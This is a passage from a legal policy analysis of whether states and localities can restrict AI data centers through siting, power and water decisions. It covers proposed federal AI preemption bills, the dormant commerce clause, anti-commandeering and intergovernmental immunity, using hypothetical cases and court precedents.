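None of these descriptions mentions zoning, electricity or water. Ordinary decisions about data centers would avoid preemption mainly because they apply general laws or fall outside the listed subjects. Case A would survive all four proposals because a pause on large buildings does not regulate how developers build or test models.

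#### Case B under the FRONTIER Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A state with a permit condition like the one in Case B would argue that the condition adds no new duty, because the developer must already follow its framework. The developer would answer that the state has added a new punishment, as Wisconsin did in *Gould*. The developer probably has the better argument, especially because the bill sets its own penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

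The bill would let state attorneys general sue for that penalty if they opt in. This could be a reasonable trade for a state, because a 30-day breach could cost a developer $30 million, 30 times California's maximum for a violation. But the state could no longer threaten the developer's site, and that threat may matter more than the penalty to a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

A state rule for cloud companies that host AI developers might survive preemption. The bill restricts duties on "AI developers", so a state could argue that it can still require a cloud company to identify its large customers and keep records of their chip use, as SB 1047 would have done. That argument would not work for a company that is both host and developer. The Great American AI Act's wording is riskier for the state, because it covers any law that specifically regulates model development, no matter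 who has to obey it.

#### Case C and federal emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and then challenge the order in a federal court in Washington, D.C.

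The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes this as the only way any "federal actor" may restrict a model on those grounds. A state in Case C would point out that it is not a federal actor. The developer would rely on *Crosby*, arguing that Congress gave one official carefully limited authority and that a state upsets that balance by cutting off electricity indefinitely. That argument is strongest if the secretary has considered the same training run and decided to let it continue. It is weaker if no federal official has considered the run and the state is enforcing a promise the developer made to it.

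#### Timing and the November revision

The advocacy group ARI objects that the July bill would override state laws immediately, while the private auditors meant to check developers would take years to establish. During that time, a state might be unable to enforce its own audit rules and have no working federal ones. ARI also says that the override has no end date. Fiefia criticized the bill in December for a three-year override, but that limit comes from the June draft, and Trahan's summary of the July bill doesn't include a time limit.

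Trahan announced on November 19 that the revised bill would override only state laws that protect the public less than the federal law does. This approach, called floor preemption, resembles the Clean Air Act, which sets minimum requirements and lets states go further. Trahan has not released the full text.

A floor would help a state with stricter testing rules, but it is less clear that it would protect the condition in Case B. That condition requires no more testing than the developer has already promised and only increases the penalty for a breach. A court would have to decide whether a harsher penalty makes a law "more protective". The revised bill could settle this in one sentence by preserving additional state remedies as well as stricter state standards.

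Neither version is likely to become law this year. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, but as of November 29 no preemption statute had passed. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress begins in January, and sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. But Democrats alone would be four votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds needed in both houses to override a presidential veto.

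#### Barrett's bill against federal override

A bill from Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, would prohibit federal agencies from overriding local decisions on data centers, according to WKAR's *Barrett legislation would bar federal override of local data center decisions*. The Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act would also stop agencies from using federal money to make states and localities give up their authority. Barrett introduced it during a close race for reelection in which data centers were a major issue.

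The ban on using federal money as pressure would be the more useful part of Barrett's bill, because the 2025 order directs agencies to consider using it that way over state AI laws. The bill would prevent this when the state law concerned a data center. It would not stop agencies from threatening a state's grants over a law like SB 53, which regulates developers.

As WKAR describes it, the bill restricts only agencies. A builder could still sue a county under the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The bill also could not stop a later Congress from taking over data center siting, since any Congress can repeal what an earlier one passed.

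## Interstate commerce: limits that apply without any act of Congress

Even if Congress never passes a law on AI, a state that withholds land, power or water can lose in court for interfering with interstate trade. The Supreme Court has long inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce a limit on the states themselves, known as the dormant commerce clause. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for an industry group, divides the doctrine into three tests. A court can ask them in order:

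1. Does the law discriminate against out-of-state businesses or customers?
2. Does it control conduct that takes place wholly in other states?
3. Is its burden on interstate trade clearly excessive compared with its local benefits?

Courts nearly always strike down laws that discriminate against interstate commerce and usually uphold those that don't, though the Supreme Court has left some doubt about how the other two tests work.

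### Keeping a resource for residents

In *New England Power v. New Hampshire* (1982), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a state may not give its residents priority access to natural resources within its borders, or to products made from them, unless Congress allows it. New England Power's hydroelectric plants in New Hampshire had a capacity of about 420 MW, but the company sold most of its power in Massachusetts and Rhode Island. A 1913 law let New Hampshire's utilities commission stop exports of hydropower that the state needed. In 1980 the commission used that law to order the company to stop exporting its hydropower, estimating that local customers could save about $25 million a year. The Court struck down the order.

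The order would not have physically kept any electricity in New Hampshire, because the plants fed a grid that six states shared. The commission apparently wanted the company to sell New Hampshire utilities an equal amount of power at a price that reflected the low cost of hydropower. A state can therefore break the rule by reserving the financial benefit of a resource, even if the resource still crosses the border.

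New Hampshire also argued that Congress had given it permission through a clause in the Federal Power Act that preserved states' "lawful authority" over hydropower exports. The Court answered that the clause only preserved powers that were already lawful. The White House's proposal to preserve state zoning laws would probably work the same way, protecting those laws from federal preemption without authorizing a zoning law that discriminated against outsiders.

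Joy Sporhase and Delmer Moss owned farmland on both sides of the Nebraska-Colorado border and irrigated all of it from a well in Nebraska. Nebraska required a permit to take groundwater out of the state, and would grant one only if the other state allowed its groundwater to flow to Nebraska, which Colorado did not. In *Sporhase v. Nebraska* (1982), the Court held that groundwater is an article of commerce and struck down this condition.

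The Court accepted Nebraska's other conditions, such as a requirement that the withdrawal be consistent with conservation, partly because the state also restricted water use by its own farmers. It suggested that a very dry state might justify a complete ban on water exports if it could prove a close link between the ban and saving water.

A state that refuses power or water to every data center is in a much stronger position, because it isn't reserving anything for local data centers. In *Philadelphia v. New Jersey* (1978), the Court struck down New Jersey's ban on most out-of-state waste in landfills that remained open to the state's own waste. But it said that New Jersey could slow the flow of all waste into its landfills, even if this affected interstate trade. One reason for the distinction is that if a refusal also hurts local landowners and construction workers, they can vote against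 the officials who made it, which out-of-state companies cannot do.

New York's moratorium is evenhanded in this sense. According to the National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, it covers data centers by size and use, not by where the owner is based. A state would come much closer to New Hampshire's mistake if it approved a campus only on condition that the host reserve a fifth of its computing capacity for local companies.

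A law can burden only out-of-state companies without discriminating against them. The largest AI developers are headquartered in a handful of states, so in most states a rule for such companies would burden only out-of-state firms. Maryland barred companies that produced or refined petroleum from running gas stations, though it had no such companies of its own. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Court upheld the law against a claim of discrimination because other out-of-state companies could still sell gasoline there on equal terms.

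A state may also favor its own public facilities. Beveridge & Diamond's *Dormant Commerce Claim Challenging Solid Waste Flow Control Proceeds to Discovery* contrasts two Supreme Court cases on local rules about where waste had to go. In 1994 the Court struck down a rule that favored a private company, and in 2007 it upheld one that favored a publicly owned site. A state could therefore probably let its own computing cluster expand during a moratorium, but exempting one private local company would be much riskier.

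### Conduct in other states

For decades, courts read several pricing cases to mean that a state could not control commerce outside its borders, whatever its motive. In one of them, *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that required out-of-state beer suppliers to affirm that their prices in Connecticut were no higher than in neighboring states.

Pork producers relied on these cases when they challenged a California law banning the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in, or from their offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost of compliance would fall on companies in other states. The Court rejected the challenge in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It said the earlier cases had involved states protecting local businesses and had not created an "almost per se" rule against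 laws that affect business elsewhere. The producers had conceded that the law treated California's pig farmers the same as those in other states. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) describes the decision as narrowing the doctrine.

It is unclear how much of the old rule survives. According to Arnold & Porter, the Court left open whether other parts of the Constitution limit a state's power to regulate conduct wholly outside its borders. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down Minnesota's attempt to control the price of drugs that manufacturers sold to wholesalers outside the state. The memo suggests that a North Dakota law on how companies develop AI in other states could also be vulnerable, especially if their work had little effect in North Dakota. A law regulating AI that companies developed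 or sold in North Dakota would be much easier to defend.

This distinction helps governments that deny land, power or water, because what they withhold is inside their own territory. It hurts a state that wants to regulate hosting in other states, as Washington State might with Amazon's machines in Indiana. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down the part of a California law that required a royalty when a California resident resold art in another state. The location of a cloud company's headquarters is a similarly weak reason for a state to control the company's machines elsewhere.

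### Burdens and benefits

Under the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats everyone alike is valid unless its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. The company Bruce Church grew cantaloupes in Arizona and packed them 31 miles away in California. Arizona officials ordered it to pack them in Arizona so that the boxes would identify the fruit as Arizonan. To comply, the company would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000. The Supreme Court struck down the order because Arizona's interest in its growers' reputation was too slight to justify that expense.

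The pork case left this test unsettled. The producers lost five to four, but the five justices who ruled against them did not agree on why:

| Justices | View of the pork producers' claim |
|---|---|
| Gorsuch and Thomas | Courts can't weigh costs to farmers against moral benefits, and the producers had not alleged a substantial burden anyway |
| Barrett | The producers had alleged a substantial burden, but courts can't weigh it against moral benefits |
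| Sotomayor and Kagan | Courts can do this kind of balancing, but the producers had not alleged a substantial burden |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh and Jackson | The producers had alleged enough for the case to continue |

Only four justices joined the part of the opinion that found no substantial burden, according to the Supreme Court's summary, though Arnold & Porter's memo attributes that finding to the majority. Barrett and the four dissenters thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden. The dissenters cited an estimate that compliance would add more than $13, or 9.2%, to the cost of producing a pig. A builder with similar evidence that data center restrictions had raised the cost of computing across the country might therefore avoid dismissal long enough to demand a county's records. It would still be unlikely to win, because courts rarely struck down laws under *Pike* even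 before the pork case.

Arnold & Porter expects the best remaining *Pike* claims to involve laws that a company cannot avoid by leaving the state or running its operations there separately. Claims may also be stronger where a company can't pass the cost on to its customers, or where the law hurts customers in other states much more than local ones. Most siting rules don't fit these descriptions. A builder can go to another county or state, and if a moratorium in New York made AI services more expensive, New Yorkers would pay more too.

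### When the government is the seller

Under the market-participant exception, a state that buys or sells as a business may favor its own residents. For 20 years, Reeves, a Wyoming concrete company, had bought most of its cement from a plant owned by South Dakota. When cement ran short in 1978, the plant served South Dakotans first, and Reeves had to cut its production by about three-quarters. In *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), the Court ruled five to four that the state could choose its customers as a private company would.

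The Court noted that cement is a manufactured product and that South Dakota had not restricted access to the limestone used to make it. A city that generates its own electricity is in a similar position. The exception may be weaker for a city that sells river water or groundwater, because these are natural resources. But *Sporhase* suggested that water a state has worked to conserve is somewhat like goods the state produces.

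Alaska offered to sell about 49 million board feet of state-owned timber on condition that the buyer partly process the wood in Alaska before shipping it out. South-Central Timber, which usually sent logs to Japan, sued. In *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984), four of the eight justices who took part concluded that Alaska participated only in the timber market and could not use its timber sales to control the separate business of processing. Two justices disagreed, and two would have left the question to the lower courts, so this limit never had the support of a majority of the Court.

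A city-owned utility might offer power only to developers that follow their own safety frameworks. The city would argue that it was choosing its customers, as the cement plant did. The developer would compare the city to Alaska, because it would be using electricity sales to control the business of building AI models. The developer probably has the better argument. Unlike a limit on how much power a data center draws, or when, a requirement to test a model for its ability to help with biological weapons does not concern the electricity the city sells.

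The city can make an argument that Alaska could not. Alaska wanted to control timber after selling it, whereas a utility is still supplying electricity while the developer trains a model. A court might therefore treat a condition limited to training on the city's own power as a term of a continuing sale, but it almost certainly would not treat a condition covering models trained elsewhere that way. A court might also doubt that a utility with a legal monopoly and a duty to serve is acting like an ordinary business.

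Without the exception, the city would have to pass the ordinary tests, and it would have a good chance of passing them if it treated local and out-of-state developers alike. The exception is most useful to a city that wants to favor local companies. It does not protect a city from claims about speech or due process, or from the rule in *Gould* if Congress takes over the regulation of AI safety.

Tax breaks don't qualify as market participation either. Ohio gave fuel sellers a tax credit for ethanol made in Ohio, or in states that gave Ohio's ethanol similar treatment. The Court struck down this limit in *New Energy v. Limbach* (1988) because only a government can set taxes. A state could still attach a safety condition to its tax break for data centers, but could not make the terms easier for local developers.

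### Cases A, B and C

Case A, in which a county pauses approvals of all data centers above 50 MW for one year, should pass all three tests. The pause applies equally to local and out-of-state builders and only to land in the county. A year's delay in one county is a small burden on the national market, and the county gets a study of its water and power. The pause would be most at risk if it exempted a local company, or if commissioners said at a public meeting that they wanted to keep Californian companies out.

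In Case B, a state can revoke a site's permit because the developer broke its safety framework. The draft clause requires the developer to follow its framework everywhere, so Indiana could suspend a campus because the developer skipped a test in San Francisco on a model it trained in Texas. The developer would argue that Indiana was regulating its work in California and Texas. Limiting the clause to models that the developer trains, stores or runs at the site would largely answer this objection.

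The draft clause could also create conflicting requirements if several states adopted it, because the state agency must approve any new version of the framework. Suppose a developer wants to replace an old safety test with a better one for a model it trains in both Ohio and Indiana. If Ohio approved the change and Indiana refused, the developer would have to run both tests. If the two versions required incompatible procedures, it could not comply with both. In *Healy*, the Court warned against this kind of inconsistent regulation. A state could reduce the risk by accepting any revision at least as protective as the old version, or by agreeing with other states to recognize each other's approvals.

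Otherwise, the burden in Case B is fairly modest, because the developer wrote the framework itself and SB 53 may already require the developer to follow it. The state would also have a serious benefit to weigh against that burden, although a court might question how much one site permit would help prevent a catastrophe.

Case C, where a state bars utilities from serving a developer that resumed training after promising to pause, is much more vulnerable. As with equal protection, naming one out-of-state company is a problem mainly if the state spared a local rival that did the same.

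A bigger problem for the state is that the training may have happened in another state. The state could cite the pork case, which let California reject pork coming into the state because of how farmers elsewhere had raised the pigs. In Case C, though, the state might cut power to a data center that had nothing to do with the training run. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court said that a state may not penalize a company in order to change its lawful conduct in other states. The state's position would be much stronger if the developer had made the promise to the state itself, or had done some of the training there.

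A *Pike* claim would probably fail, even if the developer lost its largest campus. In *Exxon*, the Court said the commerce clause protects the interstate market, not particular companies. If a rival could rent the same computers, the market would have lost very little.

### A national market and 50 refusals

The industry's best argument is that if every state turned data centers away, each for a sensible local reason, there would be nowhere left to build, even though a data center in one state can serve customers in all of them. Vorys' *As Governments Move to Pause Data Center Development*, a legal alert from a firm that advises on data center siting, stresses that the buildings serve customers across state lines and rely on regional power and fiber networks. President Trump made a similar point about permits in December 2025, saying that if companies needed "50 different approvals from 50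 different states, you could forget it", according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026).

The argument has some basis in precedent. In *Healy*, the Court said that judges should consider what would happen if "many or every" state adopted a similar law. In the post *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, law student Farlow argues that a patchwork of state AI rules bad enough to halt AI development would almost certainly be an excessive burden under *Pike*. WilmerHale thinks builders could plausibly make this kind of argument against siting bans, but expects it to be hard to prove.

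A builder would need evidence that it had looked widely for a site and could not find one, which would be hard to show today. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to halt new data centers. But the country has more than 3,000 counties, most of the pauses are temporary, and companies are still building very large campuses.

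States can reply that deciding where a large building may go is a local matter, and that a refusal is fair if it applies to everyone. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that differences between state AI laws are not in themselves a constitutional injury. Courts expect states to differ, and normally step in only if a state is protecting its own economy or companies can't realistically comply. The essay is about AI services, which companies can adjust for users in each state. They can't adjust a data center that way, but a builder that one county turns away has to find another site rather than follow conflicting rules.

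The states have the stronger argument for now. Fifty refusals would be a severe burden, but they would be consistent with each other, so the Court's warning in *Healy* about conflicting rules would not apply. Congress could also override the refusals. In the pork case, the Court urged "extreme caution" before judges strike down evenhanded state laws that Congress has left alone.

### No data center ruling so far

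As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided a dormant commerce clause claim about a data center, although a ruling could have gone unreported. In November, The Legal 500 listed the clause among possible grounds for challenging a moratorium but noted a "paucity of case law" on such challenges.

Builders have mostly relied on arguments other than interstate commerce. Heatmap News' *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (2026) describes federal suits based on due process and equal protection. The National Law Review's summary of RCM Hill's claims against Hill County, Texas, lists no interstate commerce claim. The company dropped its $100 million suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. NewsChannel 5's account of the ruling against DC Blox in Nashville doesn't mention a commerce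 claim either.

Builders have often won on state law alone. In September a judge found that Imperial County, California, had not shown the immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare that an emergency moratorium requires (Dodd, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*, 2026). In November a St. Louis judge threw out two conditions on a permit for a 120 MW data center (KBIA, *Judge throws out some renewable energy requirements*, 2026). One required the builder to supply at least 2.4 MW of its own renewable power, and the other required the city's aldermen to approve its community benefits agreement. The judge ruled that the city's Board of Adjustment was an administrative body and could not make policy. Courts generally avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on narrower grounds like these, so a ruling on interstate commerce could take years.

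The closest AI case, xAI's suit against Colorado, ended without a ruling on the commerce question when the state replaced its law. xAI had argued that the law regulated conduct outside Colorado because it covered any system that affected even one Colorado resident. It also argued that the law failed the *Pike* test, according to the National Law Review. The Justice Department did not make the commerce argument in that case but may raise it in future suits. The memo creating its AI task force lists unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce among the grounds for challenging state laws, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

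## Refusing to help the federal government and obstructing it

A state that opposes a data center may face the federal government as well as a company, because the federal government may want the center built or want to use it. The anti-commandeering rule lets a state refuse to help carry out federal policy, but intergovernmental immunity bars it from controlling what the federal government does. A state that denies land, power or water will usually describe this as refusing to help, while its opponents will call it obstruction.

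### What Congress cannot order

By the 1980s only three states had disposal sites for low-level radioactive waste, such as contaminated filters and clothing, and they no longer wanted to take other states' waste. In 1985 Congress pressed the other states to arrange their own disposal. It offered them money and let the three states charge more for waste from states that fell behind, and eventually refuse it. As a last resort, any state that had not arranged disposal by 1996 would have to take ownership of its producers' waste or compensate them for harm caused by its failure to do so.

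In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld Congress's financial incentives for states to arrange disposal of their radioactive waste and its rules on access to disposal sites. But it struck down, six to three, the last resort, which required states that failed to arrange disposal to take ownership of the waste. A state could avoid this only by regulating waste as Congress wanted, so either way it would be carrying out a federal program. The Court was also concerned that voters angry about a waste dump might punish state officials for a decision made in Washington.

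*Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule to individual officers. Congress had ordered local police chiefs and sheriffs to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers until a national computer system was ready. Sheriffs from Montana and Arizona sued, and the Court ruled five to four that Congress could not make them do federal work, even if the task was temporary and fairly light.

A 1992 federal law barred states from authorizing sports betting, and New Jersey wanted to repeal part of its own ban. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that forbidding a state legislature to pass a law is as much a command as ordering it to pass one.

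Congress can still regulate private parties directly, for example by banning sports betting. Under *Murphy*, a federal law preempts state law only if it gives rights to private parties or imposes duties on them. Two counties argued that federal laws on sharing immigration information overrode a New Jersey directive limiting cooperation with immigration agents. A federal appeals court, applying *Murphy*, disagreed because those laws regulate governments, not private actors, according to ABA Journal's *Federal law doesn't preempt New Jersey's ban on immigration cooperation*.

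Congress therefore could not order a county board to rezone farmland for a data center, but it could give builders a federal right to build without rezoning, and the board's refusal would no longer matter. Water is harder to secure this way. A federal law can make a permit unnecessary, but someone still has to run the pumps, and in most places that person works for a city or a public authority. The anti-commandeering rule gives local governments much more protection when they refuse to supply something than when they refuse to permit it.

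Congress can override some refusals to supply. It can order a privately owned electric utility to serve a customer, because the rule against commandeering protects only governments. It may also regulate a state's business activities if it regulates private businesses the same way. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Court unanimously upheld a federal law that restricted states' sale of drivers' personal information. Congress might therefore be able to require all water systems, public and private, to serve large customers without discrimination. Cities would argue that the law in *Condon* only restricted sales, while this one would require them to supply water. The Court has not settled the question.

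Congress may also require states to consider a policy without requiring them to adopt it. In *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), the Court narrowly upheld a law requiring state utility commissions to consider certain federal standards. The pending Ratepayer Protection Act uses the same technique.

Congress can also get around the rule by attaching conditions to federal funding. In 2012 the Court found that threatening to withhold all of a state's Medicaid funding, worth more than 10% of a typical state budget, was coercion. A water-system grant is worth far less, so a court would probably not consider a threat to withhold one coercive.

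Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, propose much broader protection for localities than current law gives them. Under their proposal, local institutions could reject algorithmic tools that governments use to make decisions, and federal agencies could not compel or preempt local authority. The proposal concerns government use of AI, not the buildings where companies train it.

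### What a state cannot control

Intergovernmental immunity goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing the national bank. Under the modern test, a state may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or its contractors. In 2022 the Court unanimously struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for workers at the Hanford nuclear site to get compensation for illness, because the law applied only to people working for federal contractors there.

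A state can usually apply its ordinary laws to federal contractors, even if this costs the federal government money. In 1943, for instance, the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania enforce its minimum milk price against a dairy that sold to an Army camp. A ban on a contractor's whole business is harder to classify. Two appeals courts have considered such bans in recent years.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relies on private companies to hold many of the people it detains. California banned private detention centers in 2019, and GEO Group, a prison company, sued. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled eight to three that the ban was probably unconstitutional as applied to GEO's ICE centers. The ban regulated only the companies, but because ICE depended on them, it would have let California override ICE's choice of how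 to detain people.

New Jersey's narrower ban, passed in 2021, prohibited counties and companies from signing or renewing contracts for civil immigration detention. CoreCivic, which ran a 304-bed center in Elizabeth, sued before its ICE contract came up for renewal. In August 2023, a judge permanently blocked the state from enforcing the law against the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *CoreCivic, Inc. v. Murphy*.

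The state appealed, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against it two to one in *CoreCivic, Inc. v. Governor of New Jersey* (2025). New Jersey argued that its law regulated only sellers of detention, not the government as buyer. Judge Stephanos Bibas replied that only the federal government buys immigration detention, so banning its sale stops the government from buying it. He also found that the law substantially interfered with ICE's work. Without the Elizabeth center, officers would have had to drive detainees more than 250 miles to central Pennsylvania. The state suggested that ICE could buy or lease its own building, but Bibas still considered the law a ban.

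Judge Thomas Ambro dissented, arguing that immunity covers only laws that regulate the federal government itself or discriminate against it, and that New Jersey's law did neither. If Congress wanted to protect private detention, he wrote, it could pass a law. Otherwise, he warned, judges would have to decide without guidance how much interference is too much.

Bibas called the holding narrow. It covers a state ban in a market where the federal government is the only possible customer for a service that carries out a core federal power. The decision does not directly protect data centers, because they have millions of other customers. But his second reason, substantial interference, could apply to a market with many customers if a later court treated it as separate from the first.

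New Jersey's law also barred counties from detaining immigrants for ICE, and three counties stopped. The decision struck down the part of the law that obstructed the federal government but left this refusal to help in place. In *McHenry County v. Raoul* (2022), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld a similar Illinois restriction on counties, partly because ICE could still hire private companies.

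In 2019 King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, ordered the airport it owned to write future leases that barred the companies fueling and servicing planes there from serving ICE's deportation flights. The companies stopped, and ICE moved the flights to Yakima, across the Cascade mountains. In *United States v. King County* (2024), the Ninth Circuit struck down the order because it both regulated the federal government directly and discriminated against it. The court rejected the county's defense that it was acting as the airport's owner. The ruling is a serious warning for a city that wants to use a lease of public land to stop a host from serving a federal customer.

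#### The Supreme Court since 2025

The Supreme Court does not appear to have reviewed the California or New Jersey ban. New Jersey's attorney general said he was disappointed by the appeals court's ruling but did not say whether he would appeal, according to the New Jersey Globe's *Federal appeals court rules for-profit migrant detention centers can continue in N.J.*

On February 25, 2026, the Court limited a related argument, GEO's claim that it shares the federal government's immunity from suit. Detainees in Colorado say that GEO made them clean without pay and do other work for $1 a day, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court rules against private prison firm facing forced-work suit* (2026). The Court unanimously refused to let the company appeal before trial. Law Dork's *SCOTUS rejects private prison company GEO Group's attempt at avoiding accountability* explains that a contractor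 has a defense if it did what the government lawfully told it to do, but must prove that in court. The ruling concerned private lawsuits, so it does not overturn the decisions on state bans.

States could learn more from two other GEO cases. One is about whether Washington State can apply its minimum wage to detainees who work in GEO's center there. A court awarded $23.2 million, and in May the justices asked for the federal government's opinion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Seek Government View in GEO Detainee $1-a-Day Pay Case* (2026). The justices were scheduled to consider the case in private conference on November 13, but the docket showed no decision two weeks later, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Ugochukwu Nwauzor* (2026).

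The second case concerns a Washington law meant to protect detainees. In February, the Ninth Circuit declined to reconsider a ruling against GEO, with eight judges dissenting (Bloomberg Law, *GEO Group's Denied Re-Hearing for Injunction Decried by Judges*, 2026). In July, GEO asked the Supreme Court to take the case (U.S. Supreme Court, *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Bob Ferguson*, 2026). If the justices accept either case, they could decide how far a state may regulate a contractor without banning it. A state that wants to apply safety conditions to a data center with federal customers needs to know that limit.

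### Four refusals

#### Personal liberty laws

Before the Civil War, federal law let slaveholders seize people who had escaped to free states. Pennsylvania made it a crime to take someone away as a slave without getting a certificate from a judge. In 1837 Edward Prigg seized Margaret Morgan and her children and took them to Maryland without a certificate, and Pennsylvania convicted him of kidnapping. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), holding that a state could not obstruct the federal right to recapture. But Justice Joseph Story added that states did not have to use their officers to enforce that right.

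Several northern states took up that suggestion. In 1843, Massachusetts barred its officials from helping with recaptures and closed its jails to captured people. Congress responded in 1850 by creating a federal system in which commissioners heard the cases and marshals could order bystanders to help. Commissioners earned $10 if they sent a person into slavery and $5 if they did not.

Wisconsin went further than withholding help. In 1854 a crowd broke into a Milwaukee jail and freed Joshua Glover, who had escaped slavery in Missouri. Federal officials arrested Sherman Booth, an abolitionist editor, for his part in the rescue, and Wisconsin's supreme court ordered his release. In *Ableman v. Booth* (1859), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a state court could not free a federal prisoner. Northern states could make recapture slower and more expensive by refusing to help, but they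 had no legal power to stop federal officers from doing it themselves.

#### Sanctuary laws

California passed three laws in 2017 to limit its part in deportations. One restricted what local police could tell immigration agents and whom they could hand over. The second penalized private employers that voluntarily let agents into nonpublic parts of a workplace. The third had the state inspect detention centers.

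The Justice Department sued in 2018. In *United States v. California* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld the limits on police, although it accepted that they might well make deportation harder. The federal government argued that the state was discriminating against immigration agents, but the court replied that a state's right not to help would be worthless if every refusal counted as discrimination. It let most of the inspections continue but found that California probably could not impose one extra review on immigration centers alone. The penalties for employers, which a lower court had already blocked, remained blocked. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020.

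The federal government also tried to withhold police grants from uncooperative cities, and most appeals courts that considered this ruled against it. The lawsuits have continued. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey (2026) appears to have dismissed in June a federal suit accusing Newark, Hoboken, Jersey City and Paterson of violating both preemption and intergovernmental immunity.

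#### Cannabis

California legalized medical marijuana in 1996 while federal law prohibited it. In 2002 county deputies visited Diane Monson, a patient who grew six plants, and concluded that she had broken no state law. Federal agents destroyed the plants anyway after a three-hour standoff. The Supreme Court upheld their power to do so in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), ruling that Congress could ban even marijuana that people grew for themselves.

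The federal government had won the legal dispute completely, but it had never had enough agents to replace the state and local police who made nearly all marijuana arrests. About half the states later legalized recreational use. Since late 2014, Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana programs.

This is the most successful of the four refusals, and it worked because federal policy depended on state labor. Data centers depend on local governments in a similar way for water and sewers, but much less for electricity, which mostly comes from private utilities that Congress can regulate directly.

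#### Missouri's gun law

Missouri's Second Amendment Preservation Act of 2021 declared several kinds of federal gun law invalid in the state. It barred Missouri officials from enforcing them and let private citizens sue a police department for $50,000 per violation. Some departments withdrew from joint task forces with federal agents.

The Justice Department sued in 2022 and won in the district court. In 2024 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, agreed that the whole act was unconstitutional. Missouri argued that it could withdraw its help for any reason. The court accepted that it could withdraw its help, but not by declaring federal law invalid. The Supreme Court declined to hear the state's appeal in 2025.

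Missouri could probably have achieved much of what it wanted with one sentence telling its police not to help the federal government. A county that opposes federal AI policy should likewise say what its own employees will not do, and avoid declaring that policy void within its borders.

### Whose data center is it?

Most of these protections and limits depend on whom the data center serves.

A developer that trains models for its own business has no intergovernmental immunity, even if the president calls AI a national priority, so the state can apply its ordinary laws to the company. But the anti-commandeering rule doesn't protect a state law that burdens the company and conflicts with an act of Congress. In Case C, a state that forbids private utilities to serve a developer is giving orders to other companies, not withholding its own help. If Congress gave AI developers a right to buy electricity,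 that law would preempt the state's order. A city that ran its own utility could at least argue that Congress was commandeering its employees.

A federal contract gives a developer some protection, but only for its federal work. A state could still enforce its noise limits and general tax laws. It could not cut off utilities to a campus because the developer sells to the Pentagon, since that would discriminate against a federal contractor. A law against hosting military AI would be even more like New Jersey's ban on detention contracts. New Jersey conceded at oral argument that its reasoning would let all 50 states forbid contractors to build weapons for the military, and Bibas treated this as a reason to reject the state's position.

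Case B is harder, because its permit condition applies to every large developer that uses the site. The state would say it was enforcing a neutral rule. The developer would cite *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), in which the Supreme Court overturned a contractor's conviction for working on an Air Force base without a state license. Because the Air Force had already judged the company fit for the job, Arkansas could not add its own test. A state that suspends a permit over a skipped safety test is also second-guessing a federal agency's choice of contractor.

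The developer's argument should cover only the computers that do federal work. If those computers fill 5% of a campus, the state could exempt them and still suspend the rest. The exemption would be much harder to write if the Pentagon used the same model as everyone else, because a condition on how the developer trains that model would also affect the Pentagon.

A federal agency has the strongest position. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Kentucky could not require Army bases to get state air permits because Congress had not clearly consented. Congress gave that consent the next year. The county in Case A therefore could not apply its pause to a data center that an agency builds and runs for itself, unless Congress had consented.

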